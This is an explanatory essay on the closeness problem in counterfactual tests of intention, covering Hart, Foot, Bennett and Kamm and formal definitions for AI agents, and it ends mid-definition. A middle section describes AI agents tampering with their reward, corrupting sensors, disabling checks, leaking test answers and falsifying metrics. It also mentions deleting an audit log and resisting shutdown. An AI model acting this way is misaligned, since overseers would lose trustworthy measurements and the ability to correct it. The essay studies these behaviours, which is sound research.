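# The closeness problem for counterfactual tests of intended harm in AI agents

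## The counterfactual test and why it is applied to AI agents

In moral philosophy and criminal law, a counterfactual test is a way to tell whether an agent intended an effect of its action or only foresaw it. The tester imagines that the effect is different or absent, and asks how the agent's reasons or choice would change. Philosophers developed the test for humans, mostly in arguments about killing in war and medicine. Computer scientists have since adapted it to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions to pursue a goal. The test's best-known weakness is the closeness problem, which is that an agent can often claim, with some justification, that it intended only something very close to a harm and not the harm itself.

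The standard illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The strategic bomber, also called the tactical bomber, destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will also kill civilians nearby. Philosophers who use the example stipulate that the number and probability of deaths are the same in both raids. In Michael Bratman's 1987 version, which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, the civilians are children in a school next to the factory, and the strategic bomber worries a lot about them before deciding that the raid is worth their deaths. The example has a historical model in British bombing orders. According to Di Nucci, the orders in June 1940 still required crews to identify and aim at particular targets, but by November they were simply to aim at the centre of a city.

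Both pilots' end, or final goal, is victory. The terror bomber plans to achieve it through the civilian deaths, so the deaths are a means. An effect is intended if the agent acts in order to bring it about, whether as an end or as a means, so the terror bomber intends the deaths. The strategic bomber foresees the deaths but does not act in order to bring them about, so for him they are a side effect. According to the legal philosopher Antony Duff, in the chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, an action has at least partly failed if an intended effect does not occur, but whether a side effect occurs makes no difference to the action's success or failure.

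A person can intend an effect without liking it, and neither pilot has to want anyone dead for its own sake. Intention is also separate from motive, since a person can intend a killing out of hatred or kindness. Likelihood does not determine whether an effect is intended either. Someone who aims a rusty gun at a victim, with little hope that it will fire, still intends the death.

The distinction matters morally under the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a means or an end is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* starts with Thomas Aquinas, who held that a man may kill an attacker if he aims to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Traditional Catholic versions absolutely forbid killing an innocent person as a means, while a secular version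 may only require a stronger justification for it. Both versions allow a harmful side effect only if the good is large enough to offset it, and plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm small. A doctor who treats kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine therefore cannot justify it by saying he only foresaw the death. Under this doctrine, the strategic raid may be permissible if the factory is important enough, but the terror raid is not.

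Some philosophers question whether the distinction deserves that weight. In *Morality and Consequences*, lectures published in 1980, Jonathan Bennett agrees that one pilot intends the deaths and the other does not, but he cannot see why this should make a moral difference. Di Nucci reports that he tested experimentally for the supposed moral intuition and found no evidence of it. One can use a test of intention without taking a side on this question, as long as the two pilots do differ in what they intend.

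### Taking the effect away

The philosopher Frances Kamm (2025) states the test in *Intention and Genocide*. The Genocide Convention defines the crime by an intent to destroy a group, and Kamm wants a way to tell whether an army that also had military aims had that intent. In her version, the removal form of the test, we suppose that, contrary to fact, the act would not cause an effect the agent foresaw. If this would give the agent "at least some reason not to do the act", or to change to an act that did lead to the effect, then the agent intended the effect. Otherwise, the agent merely foresaw it, even if it foresaw it as certain.

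Kamm asks about reasons because the more obvious question, whether the agent would still have acted, gives wrong answers. Suppose a state plans to bomb enemy soldiers and also wants the civilians around them dead, but then learns that the civilians will survive. It may bomb anyway because killing the soldiers is reason enough. This does not show that it never intended the civilian deaths. The removal form is designed to detect that the state has lost one of its reasons for bombing, even if it still bombs.

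If a state switches from one target to another of equal military value where civilians would die, its military aim cannot explain the switch, because both targets serve that aim equally well. Kamm suggests that a series of such decisions could prove genocidal intent even if every attack had a real military purpose. When an agent has no such alternative and carries on, evidence of intent is harder to get, and Kamm relies on records of how the decision was made.

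The result of the test also depends on what else is assumed to change along with the effect, as Bennett shows. If the terror bomber imagines only that no civilians will die, while still believing that the raid will lower morale, he would fly anyway, and so would the strategic bomber. If each imagines everything he could infer from there being no deaths, neither would fly. The strategic bomber believes that the factory cannot be destroyed without killing civilians, so he would infer from their survival that the factory is still standing. Bennett's solution is to change only the deaths and what they would have caused. Morale then does not fall, so the terror bomber has no reason to fly. The strategic bomber still has a reason, because the deaths do not cause the factory's destruction and it is still destroyed without them.

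Even so, Kamm herself points out that the removal form can indicate an intention where there is none. She imagines a raid on a military facility that will also kill civilians. The raid is worthwhile only because the local community, grieving for its dead, will not quickly rebuild the facility. If nobody were going to die, the commander would call the raid off, so the deaths count as intended under the test. Kamm thinks this is a mistake, because the commander acts because the deaths will occur, not in order to bring them about. She therefore also asks whether, if the facility were destroyed and the civilians turned out to be alive, the commander would do anything more to kill them, however easy, safe and undetectable it was. If he would not, he did not intend their deaths. The closeness problem is the opposite error, in which an agent passes the test even though most people would say it intended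 the harm.

### Making the effect certain

The version most closely associated with AI research, the guarantee form, supposes that the effect will happen anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, roughly, that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were that other action also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one of their examples, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would no longer want to water them if they were going to grow regardless. In another, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if the money were guaranteed, but he would have the same reason as before if the destruction of the car were guaranteed. He therefore intended to collect the money and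 did not intend to destroy the car. The guarantee form captures what lawyers call direct intent, which is having a result as one's purpose, but leaves out oblique intent, which rests on foresight that a result is virtually certain.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two forms classify the pilots. Suppose each pilot assigns a value of 10 to success, -1 to flying, and 0 to an ordinary day at home. Success means broken morale for one pilot and a destroyed factory for the other.

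| Case | Terror bomber | Strategic bomber |
|---|---|---|
| He flies and the civilians die, as planned | 9 | 9 |
| He flies and the civilians survive (removal form) | −1 | 9 |
| He stays at home and the civilians die anyway (guarantee form) | 10 | 0 |

The terror bomber would do better to stay at home if the raid would cause no deaths, or if the civilians would die whether or not he flew, because morale would then break without him. Under both forms of the test, he therefore intends the deaths. The strategic bomber still has a reason to fly in both cases, since dead civilians do not destroy a factory. If he minds the deaths, as Bratman's pilot does, their absence makes the raid more attractive to him.

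The two forms do not always agree. In Kamm's case of the grieving community, guaranteed deaths would not make staying at home as good as bombing, because the facility would still be standing. The guarantee form as just stated therefore counts the deaths as unintended, as Kamm wants. But it works poorly for agents that act for several reasons at once, none of them sufficient alone, so Ward and colleagues amend it to let the tester guarantee a bundle of outcomes. Every member of the smallest bundle that makes the alternative as good then counts as intended. In Kamm's case, one such bundle is the destruction of the facility together with the deaths, so the amended form counts the deaths as intended and her problem returns.

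### Proxies and tampering

The people who build AI agents can seldom measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in such as a score or a sensor reading. For example, a company that wants its platform to show people useful posts may count likes. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that a program computes from information about the world, and it is usually a proxy too.

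Reward tampering occurs when an AI agent interferes with the process that computes or records its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out that it can write its own update that replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the danger to training a bear cub with fish, because the training can fail once the cub is an adult grizzly that understands its own strength. Tampering differs from what *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in how its designers specified the reward but doesn't interfere with the process that computes or records it.

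Sensor corruption happens one step earlier, when the agent interferes with a measuring device so that the reading no longer tracks the facts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for the number of paperclips a sensor counts, and that modifies the sensor to send higher numbers. Because the forged number can be very high, the plan can be attractive to the agent even if the agent estimates only a 1% chance that it will work. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a kind of reward tampering, because the false reading feeds into the reward. But an agent can also corrupt measurements that people rely on. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes the worry as a system manipulating several measurements to create an illusion of good results.

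Everitt and colleagues judged that the agents of their day were mostly incapable of serious tampering. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites later work in which agents disabled checks in a program, leaked the answers to a test or falsified intermediate metrics. It adds that an agent that rewrites the software around itself can pass such a change on to its later versions.

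### What the test offers to people who study AI

Suppose an agent that works on a company's servers deletes an audit log. If it was only clearing disk space, the loss of the log is a side effect, and a spare disk should solve the problem. If its aim was to destroy the record, a spare disk won't help, and a failed attempt gives it a reason to try again. The overseers see the same deletion in both cases but need different remedies. Bennett draws the same contrast between a terror bomber, who has reason to drop another bomb if he sees a survivor in the rubble, and a strategic bomber, who may rejoice at the sight. He denies that this difference makes one man morally worse, but it is still useful to anyone who has to predict and contain an agent. The test also identifies harmful means that the agent does not value for themselves. On Ward and colleagues' account, a robot that resists being switched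 off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to resist, because resisting is a step in its plan.

The test is also attractive because it seems to need only the agent's choices. Researchers have been wary of ascribing intentions to AI systems, and Ward and colleagues mention one definition of lying for language models that omits intent because nobody had defined it clearly for them. Ward and colleagues' behavioural version of the test does not need access to the agent's beliefs or goals. The tester fixes an outcome in the environment and watches whether the agent changes what it does. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the guarantee form for similar reasons and calls it "behavioral rather than mentalistic". *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses Duff's account of intention and notes that it does not explicitly require planning,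 but concedes that applying the idea of belief to such simple learners may stretch it.

The test is in one respect easier to apply to an AI agent than to a government or a pilot, because a tester can often rerun the agent with one thing altered. Nobody can rerun a war with the civilians out of danger, and Kamm observes that one rarely has access to a state's reasons apart from their effect on what it does. But observing an AI agent's choices raises the same problem that led Kamm to ask about reasons, since an agent that loses one reason for an action may still take it for a second, sufficient reason. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural version of the test agrees with the version based on the agent's own beliefs and goals only for an agent that chooses optimally under every such alteration and never picks one policy over another without a strict gain, conditions that real systems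 at best approximate.

The cases of the bombers, garages and audit logs are easy because what the agent seeks is plainly distinct from the harm, as a factory is distinct from the people who live beside it. Often the two are much closer. Bennett went on to argue that even the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead for long enough to end the war, and an agent that alters a sensor may need only a high number. This raises the question of what the counterfactual test finds when the agent's aim and the harm can hardly be separated.

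## How Hart, Foot and Bennett defeat the test

The closeness problem came into modern philosophy through the case of craniotomy. A woman in labour will die unless a surgeon crushes the skull of the child stuck in her birth canal. Catholic moralists who used the doctrine of double effect held that he must not operate. They argued that he would only foresee the mother's death if he stood back, but would intend the child's death if he crushed its skull. The same moralists allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although this also kills the foetus, because they counted that death as a side effect.

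The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised an objection in "Intention and Punishment" (1967, reprinted in *Punishment and Responsibility*, 1968). As Philippa Foot summarises it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the child's death is not strictly a means to saving the mother, because it is the changed shape of the head that helps her. If the child somehow survived with a crushed skull, the surgeon would have just as much reason to operate, so under the removal form of the test he does not intend the death. Hart's point was that anyone who separates direct from oblique intention should, to be consistent, class the death as foreseen and unwanted, whatever they think of the operation.

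Hart's essay also discusses a man who planted a bomb to blow a hole in a prison wall. In *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, Duff argues that this man did not act with the intention of killing, even if he foresaw deaths, because his action would not have failed if nobody had died. That verdict is fairly easy to accept because a wall and the people near it are separate things. But the same verdict applies to the surgeon, who damages the child's own head.

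If the two operations are alike, one can class the death of the foetus as a side effect in both or as part of the means in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joseph Boyle for the difficulty of seeing why the death is not a side effect in both an abortion that saves the mother and a hysterectomy, and Nancy Davis for the difficulty of seeing why it is not part of the means in both. Bennett similarly says that a rule against intentional killing would forbid neither the craniotomy nor the hysterectomy, while a rule against all killing of the innocent would forbid both.

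### The man in the cave

Foot thought Hart's reading was reasonable, given the language the doctrine's defenders had used, but would make nonsense of the doctrine. She illustrates this with a party of cavers who let a fat man lead the way out. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite. In one version, his head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the rest if they do nothing. In the other, rescuers will free him in due course. The cavers could blow him up and then say that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces", or only to blast him out of the way.

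Under the removal form, their explanation is correct, because they need an open passage and would have had the same reason to light the fuse if the man had somehow survived the explosion. Foot finds this ridiculous and thinks the doctrine's defenders would rightly reject it, but she also thinks they would have considerable difficulty saying where to draw the line. If anything very close to an agent's aim counts as part of the aim, the defenders must explain what "close" means.

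Foot sets the closeness problem aside and tests the doctrine of double effect on cases where nobody disputes what the agent intends. In one of them, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom the staff cannot move. His death does not help save the five, so it is plainly a side effect. Foot thinks it would be wrong to make the gas, but right to save five patients with a scarce drug even if another patient, who needs all of it, dies. The doctrine cannot explain why the cases differ, because the one patient's death is a side effect in both. She concludes that the distinction between injuring people and failing to bring them aid matters much more than the distinction between direct and oblique intention.

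Foot judges the cavers' excuse separately from what they do. She thinks it reasonable to use the dynamite if the man is going to drown anyway, even assuming that they intend his death. She counts this as a great objection to the view that one may never directly intend the death of an innocent person.

### The bomber whose victims need only seem dead

Bennett returned to the surgeon in the third of his 1980 lectures, and to the subject in *The Act Itself* (1995). He agrees with Hart about the craniotomy, and says he can "cheerfully accept" that the surgeon does not intend the child's death. But he worries that the same reasoning extends to other cases.

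Bennett starts with a harmless example. A political leader wants to prevent a trade union from calling a strike in December, so he breaks it up for a month. He is sure that the union will never reform, but he doesn't care about this. If he learned that it would recover in January and flourish for years, he would have just as much reason to act. The leader seems to intend the one-month break-up and only foresee the permanent one. Bennett concludes that an agent who intends a compound outcome must intend each part of it. If the leader does not intend the union to be out of action after December, he does not intend to destroy it for good.

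The same rule applies to the terror bomber. He needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" only long enough to make people believe the civilians are dead, and he needs that belief to last only long enough to speed the end of the war. He knows the bodies will stay that way, since he can't use bombs to disable people temporarily, but his plan doesn't require it. An arsonist who burns a building for the insurance likewise needs it to be in ashes only until the company pays.

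Bennett considers several ways out, but none works. A person blown apart is certain not to recover, but if certainty were enough to make an effect intended, the strategic bomber would intend the deaths as well. Refusing to divide an irreversible change into a part that lasts for a while and a part that comes afterwards would restore the ordinary verdict about the terror bomber, but it would also overturn the sensible verdict about the union. The fact that a person's death happens at a definite moment doesn't help either. On Bennett's view, people can intend only kinds of event, because nobody can have a thought about a particular event that hasn't happened yet. The terror bomber can therefore intend to dismantle bodies without intending to produce a death, even if the dismantling he produces turns out to be one.

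Bennett takes a suggestion from Gilbert Harman more seriously. If a bomber has never distinguished between disabling people for a while and killing them, perhaps we should not attribute to him an intention to do one and not the other. This would reduce the number of strange verdicts only slightly. The strange verdict returns if the bomber considers the distinction, even idly, and Bennett notes that hearing the test question could be enough to make him consider it.

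Bennett thinks the result is absurd and does not ask anyone to believe it. He argues that the idea of an effect "intended as a means" cannot have a firm theoretical basis that fits what we believe about people's intentions. Elizabeth Anscombe had dismissed worries about borderline cases by arguing that twilight does not stop anyone from telling day from night. Bennett replies that his difficulty is more like "a blazing sun in a black, star-studded sky". People may go on using the idea of an intended means and agreeing about particular cases, but he would not rest a basic moral principle on it. He admits that he has no defence against someone who keeps the principle and rejects his standards for what can support a basic moral principle.

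### The argument in steps

The three cases have a common structure, although their authors drew different conclusions from them:

1. An agent intends an effect only if it acts in order to bring that effect about, as an end or as a means.
2. If the absence of an effect would not give the agent less reason to act, the agent is not acting in order to bring it about.
3. In each case, the harm could be absent while everything the agent's plan needs still happened, and the agent would then have no less reason to act.
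4. So the agent does not intend the harm.
5. The special objection to causing harm as a means or an end applies only to harm that the agent intends.
6. So that objection does not apply to the surgeon, the cavers or the terror bomber, any more than it applies to the strategic bomber.

Philosophers who propose a criterion of closeness deny step 1. They hold that an agent also intends whatever is close enough to the strictly intended effect. The strictly intended effect is what the agent needs for its plan to work, described as narrowly as possible. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) explain that closeness is supposed to mean that an agent who intends to bomb the civilians also intends their deaths. Their epigraph is the Talmud's statement that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then disclaim responsibility for its death.

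Warren Quinn's repair denies step 5 by objecting to the deliberate involvement of the victims instead of to intended harm. Other philosophers accept all six steps and judge the agent by something other than its intentions. Foot, for example, asks whether someone inflicts an injury or fails to bring aid. Step 3 can also be challenged, at least for the terror bomber, because his plan arguably does need people to die.

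The argument applies beyond the examples first used to make it. In what Foot considers a clear case of direct intention, unemployed gravediggers distribute poisonous cooking oil to create orders for graves. But the gravediggers need only the orders. If the victims appeared dead and then recovered after the families had paid, the gravediggers would lose nothing. We can similarly narrow the description of what an agent intends for almost any harm caused as a means, because the plan seldom depends on every feature of the harm. We can't do this when the agent wants the harm for its own sake. A murderer who hates his victim and wants him dead would have less reason to shoot if the victim were only going to look dead.

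People suspected that agents could excuse themselves in this way long before Hart. In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, Roughley recalls Pascal's complaint against the Jesuits that almost any action would become permissible if the agent merely redirected his intention. The counterfactual test limits this somewhat, because it depends on the reasons the agent would have had, not on the description it offers afterwards. A strategic bomber who secretly wanted the civilians dead could not pass just by talking about the factory. The test still has difficulty with the surgeon and the cavers, who can pass it without lying.

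Roughley thinks that the craniotomy may be a dubious application of the doctrine, and that the bombers pose no real problem about which effect each man intends. That is plausible as long as we describe the terror bomber's means as killing, but Bennett argues that this description includes more than the bomber needs.

### Three ways for a harm to be close

Foot gave two answers to Hart. She said that the crushing of the skull and the death are not two events, one of which the surgeon can aim at without the other, and that even if they are two events, they are much too close. In the first answer the harm is the same event as the one the agent seeks, while in the second it is a separate event very close to it. Bennett's union is an example of a third relation.

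In some cases the harm and the thing sought are the same event under two descriptions. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, imagines a truthful magnate who promises to give billions to famine relief, saving a million lives, if you enter his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper. His death is both the death of the first mammal you see and the death of a human being, but your plan depends only on the first description. You would have had the same reason to shoot an antelope if you had seen one first, so under the test you did not intend to kill a human. In Roughley's example, a remark that saves someone's life by alerting her to a danger may also be an insult or a broken promise, without the insult or the breach being a further event that the remark causes.

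Bennett argues that an agent can intend an event under one description without intending it under another. A man may intend to pull a trigger without intending to kill his wife, even if his pulling of the trigger is the same action as his killing of her. The legal theorist Charles Fried took roughly the opposite view, writing that to stab or crush a man just is to harm him. Bennett answers that if this is a claim about what the words mean, it is false, since a stabbing isn't harmful by definition. If it is a claim about particular actions, it may be true, but it proves nothing about intention.

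In other cases the harm consists of what the agent seeks plus something more. The permanent end of the union consists of its absence in December and its absence from then on. On Bennett's account, a death consists of the body's ceasing to work and its never working again. The tester can keep everything the agent wanted and remove only the rest. Because the plan doesn't need the part that makes the harm so serious, it is very hard for the removal form to detect an intention to cause the whole harm.

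Some harms are also nearly certain to follow from what the agent seeks. If we treat the crushing of the skull and the child's death as two events, the first causes the second. Roughley points out that the link between them cannot be conceptual, because crushing a skull does not entail killing anyone. The causal link is not enough to make the death intended either. If it were, the surgeon who performs the hysterectomy would also intend the death that removing the womb causes.

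A repair that works for one of these relations may not work for another. If we hold agents responsible for the event they set out to produce under every true description of it, the rule applies to the man who shot the zookeeper. It does not apply to the surgeon if the death is an effect of the crushing, because, as Pruss says, an effect is always distinct from its cause. The rule also exempts the strategic bomber, since the explosion he wants causes the civilian deaths. If we instead hold that agents intend whatever is certain to follow from what they seek, the rule applies to the surgeon, but also to the strategic bomber.

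The cavers example shows how hard it can be to decide which relation is present. One could say that the man's death is the same event as his being blown to pieces, consists partly in it, or follows an instant later. The excuse sounds equally bad whichever of these we say.

### How to imagine the deaths away

To apply the removal form to the bombers, we have to imagine that the civilians live, which could happen in several ways. The values invented earlier for the two pilots (10 for success, −1 for flying, 0 for staying at home) show how much the test's result depends on which way we choose.

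| How the civilians come to survive | Terror bomber flies | Strategic bomber flies |
|---|---|---|
| The bombs do not go off | −1 | −1 |
| The bombs go off, but the civilians are out of town | −1 | 9 |
| The bombs go off, and the civilians look dead until the war ends, then recover | 9 | 9 |

The failure of the bombs is the most realistic of these, since the factory cannot be destroyed without killing the people beside it. Bennett notes that a report of few civilian deaths would be bad news for the strategic bomber, because it would suggest that his bombs had failed or fallen in open country. If we imagine that no civilians die because the bombs fail, both men lose their reason to fly, so under the test both intended the deaths. If we imagine that the civilians only appear to die, neither man loses that reason, so under the test neither intended the deaths. The usual verdict, which separates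 the two men, depends on choosing the middle row.

Bennett's rule that only the consequences of the deaths should change along with them was meant to select something like the middle row. It does so if people look dead because they are dead, since removing the deaths then removes the appearance, and morale holds. But in Bennett's version of the terror bomber's plan, they look dead because their bodies stop working for a time, which is part of death rather than a consequence of it. If the tester removes only the permanence, none of its consequences would have affected morale before the war ended, so the bomber has as much reason to fly as ever. The rule therefore gives opposite verdicts depending on whether the tester removes the whole death or only the part that outlasts the war.

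One could avoid the problem by always imagining that the victims are somewhere else, as in the middle row, but this would test whether the agent needs the victim rather than whether the agent needs the harm. It does give the verdicts that the Catholic moralists wanted about the two operations. With no child in the birth canal, the surgeon has no reason to perform a craniotomy, but a cancerous womb needs removing whether or not it contains a foetus. The cavers would also have no use for their dynamite if the man were not in the way. But a dentist who expects a filling to leave the patient with a sore jaw has no reason to drill if the patient isn't there, so this version of the test wrongly implies that she intends the soreness.

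### The reply that killing is the chosen means

Pruss replies to Bennett that the bomber wants people to seem dead and has chosen to achieve this by killing them, so he intends their deaths. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, gives the same answer in more detail. A convincing scene of slaughter may be all that is needed to demoralise the enemy, but something has to produce the scene. The bomber could in principle use holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he produces it by killing people.

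Fischer and colleagues imagine an objector who says that the deaths are incidental, because a bomber with a talent for Hollywood special effects could have produced the appearance of death without killing anyone. The reply is right that an agent can intend the route it took even if another was available. Someone who takes a train to work intends to take the train, even if a bus would have done just as well. If we describe the bomber's plan as one in which bombs kill people, their deaths produce an appearance, and the appearance produces surrender, then the deaths are a means in the ordinary sense.

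Bennett can still ask why the second step should be described as killing. Delaney presents him as claiming that the civilians need only lie about looking dead, but Bennett says their bodies must be inoperative for a while. Being inoperative causes them to look dead, and the permanence of death adds nothing to that. Pruss and Delaney's reply does fit how people plan, since a bomber would choose killing as a whole and not a temporary disablement that happens to last for ever. But the leader who broke up the union also chose a method he knew to be permanent, and there it seemed right to separate the month he wanted from the years he didn't. Pruss and Delaney therefore need a reason to divide the means in the union case but not in the bomber's.

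The reply doesn't work for the other two original cases, because the death isn't a step toward what the agent wants in either of them. The surgeon makes the child's head smaller by crushing it, and the death comes with the crushing or after it. The cavers clear the passage by moving the man's body, not by ending his life.

Delaney acknowledges a version of this problem in a case he takes from Mark Johnston. An evil enemy hides in an impregnable fortress and sees the outside world only through screens that register whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. The enemy will surrender if the screens show such detonations. The attackers detonate their weapons over a populated area, killing the people there. The screens respond only to the explosions, so here the deaths do not even help to produce the appearance of death. The attack seems just as bad as ordinary terror bombing,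 but the killing is no longer the means of forcing the surrender.

Delaney considers adding a principle to deal with the problem. Under this principle, an agent who acts to make a harm appear to have happened, and foresees that this will make it really happen, counts as intending the harm for the purposes of double effect. He rejects the principle because it has nothing to do with what people ordinarily mean by intending a means. It would also encourage what he calls "backsolving", which is deciding first that an action is wrong and then sorting its effects into intended and foreseen to get that answer. He prefers to say that some effects are too tightly linked for a rational agent to intend one without the other, but he admits that he cannot make this notion of closeness precise.

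One could extend the reply by holding an agent answerable for any harm that comes from its chosen means. Fischer and colleagues examine a move of this kind on behalf of Quinn's theory and find that it covers too much. In their example, Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary for a date. He invents a story about music at a coffeehouse, Sam sets off by car, and a drunken driver kills him. Sam's death results from the drive that Jack used to get rid of him, but Jack did not aim at any such harm. Requiring that the agent foresee the harm would excuse Jack but not the surgeon who removes the womb, who foresees a death that comes from his chosen means. The extended reply would therefore condemn him along with the surgeon who performs the craniotomy.

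Pruss concedes that the reply fails for the zookeeper. Someone who shoots the first mammal he sees may know that it is a man, but this knowledge does not help explain why he fires. Pruss therefore changes the doctrine of double effect so that it applies to what an agent accomplishes as well as what it intends. Before doing so, he argues that critics who use such examples to refute the doctrine must persuade us both that the harm was unintended and that the action was wrong. This is difficult because the more we feel that the action was wrong, the more inclined we are to say that the agent intended the harm.

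According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Our confidence that the cavers meant to kill the man might therefore come partly from our opinion of what they did. This wouldn't show that the surgeon or the bomber lacks the intention, but it does weaken the claim that the intention is obvious. If so, a test of intention that relied on such impressions could not be independent evidence for a moral judgement.

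### When the test finds an intention that is not there

The six-step argument uses the removal form in only one direction. It infers that an agent did not intend a harm if the agent would have no less reason to act without the harm. Kamm's case of the grieving community is a problem for the opposite inference, because the commander would have no reason to bomb without the deaths, yet Kamm denies that he intends them.

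Her explanation is that the bombs have already produced the military success by destroying the facility, and the deaths merely sustain it by delaying the rebuilding. She compares the commander to a person who decides to go on living because they will not be in pain. That person would decide otherwise if they expected pain, so its absence is a condition of their decision, but they don't go on living in order to be free of pain.

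Kamm also asks whether the commander, if he found the civilians alive after the raid, would then kill them, even if doing so were easy and undetectable. Foot had used a similar contrast in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram who steers towards one man to avoid five does not jump off and kill the man with a crowbar if the man escapes by clinging to the side of the tunnel. But a judge who orders an innocent man hanged to calm a mob must find another way to kill him if hanging him proves difficult.

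The check is harder to apply to Kamm's commander than to the tram driver, who gains nothing from the man's death. If the civilians survive, they will rebuild the facility, so the commander now has a military reason to kill them. He may refuse because he has scruples about killing civilians deliberately. But a commander who took every easy step towards victory would kill them, and the check would then count the deaths as intended, even though he had the same reasons for the original raid as the commander who refused. The result depends partly on what an agent is prepared to do next, and an AI agent that chose whatever best served its goal would be restrained by scruples only if they were part of that goal.

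The extra check also fails to catch the close harms that the removal form misses. A surgeon who found the child alive after the craniotomy would be delighted, and cavers who saw the man crawl away from the explosion would have no reason to go after him. The terror bomber would attack again if the survivors walked about where the enemy could see them, but he could leave them alone if they lay still until the surrender.

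## The same failure in formal definitions of intention

Whether the terror bomber passes the removal form depends on how the tester imagines the civilians surviving, and the test as philosophers state it leaves that open. Computer scientists have written several formal definitions of intention with AI agents in mind, but the answers these give can also depend on how the situation is described. Anyone who applies one has to write down exactly what could be different and what would change as a result, and the definition then gives a definite answer. But there is often more than one reasonable way to write this down, and in the cases that troubled Foot and Bennett, the answers differ.

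The definitions rely on causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The variable A is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. The variable for the five deaths has the equation O₁ = 1 − A, and the variable for the one death has the equation O₂ = A. To work out what would happen if a variable had a different value, the modeller replaces its equation with that value and recalculates whatever depends on it. Setting O₂ to 0 while A stays at 1 describes a world in which the agent pulls the lever and the man survives. This is close to Bennett's rule of changing only the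 deaths and what they would have caused, since everything that led up to the altered variable stays the same.

A definition of intention also needs the agent's beliefs and preferences. The modeller represents beliefs as probabilities over facts the agent can't control, and preferences as a number, called a utility, for each complete outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. All three definitions below assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

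### Three definitions

U(*a*) is the expected utility of the agent's action *a*. U(*b*, *Y* fixed) is the expected utility of an alternative action *b* when the variables in the set *Y* keep the values that *a* would have given them. The guarantee form tests whether U(*b*, *Y* fixed) is at least as high as U(*a*).

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making*, infer an agent's intentions from "counterfactual contrasts over influence diagrams". An influence diagram is a causal diagram with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and utilities. They used their model to explain people's judgements about trolley problems. Later papers describe the definition in two different ways. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the agent's intention is a minimal set of nodes *Y* such that, for some other action *b*,

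U(*b*, *Y* fixed) ≥ U(*a*).

This is the guarantee form. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds the original definition ambiguous about what it means to remove a node, and restates it in the removal form. He takes the best outcome the agent foresees and works backwards through it from the last node. At each node he forbids the value *y* that the node has in that outcome. If π is the agent's best policy as things are, and π(*Y* ≠ *y*) is its best policy under the ban, then the agent intends *Y* = *y* when

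π(*Y* ≠ *y*) ≠ π.

Kleiman-Weiner is an author of the first description, which counts in its favour, and Ashton acknowledges modifying the definition slightly. The two versions agree on many simple cases but disagree when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own definition uses the guarantee form and has two stages. An agent who does *a* intends to affect the variables *O* if there is a set *Y* that includes *O* such that

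U(*b*, *Y* fixed) ≥ U(*a*) for some *b* in REF(*a*),

and no smaller set taken from *Y* satisfies the same inequality. REF(*a*) is the reference set, meaning the alternatives with which the modeller compares the action. The second stage picks out the value that the agent intends. It must be a value that the agent thinks *a* could produce, and no other value that *a* could produce may have a higher expected utility. This stage is for cases like that of a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung, knowing that the patient may die. She intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if he dies, she did not intend his death.

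The requirement that no smaller set will do prevents side effects from counting as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis. Leaving aside the risk of prison, planting the bomb is worth 100, and so is not planting it if Rufus is guaranteed to die anyway. Guaranteeing both deaths would also make not planting it as good, but Sibella's death is superfluous, so Louis does not intend it. If each death were worth 50 to him, guaranteeing only one would make not planting the bomb worth 50, compared with 100 for planting it. Both deaths would have to be guaranteed to make the two options equally good, so he would intend both.

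The third definition, from Ward and colleagues, also uses the guarantee form. It compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂, and fixes outcomes only in particular settings, where a setting is one way that the chance events could turn out. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs to a set *Y*, and the setting to a set *W*, such that

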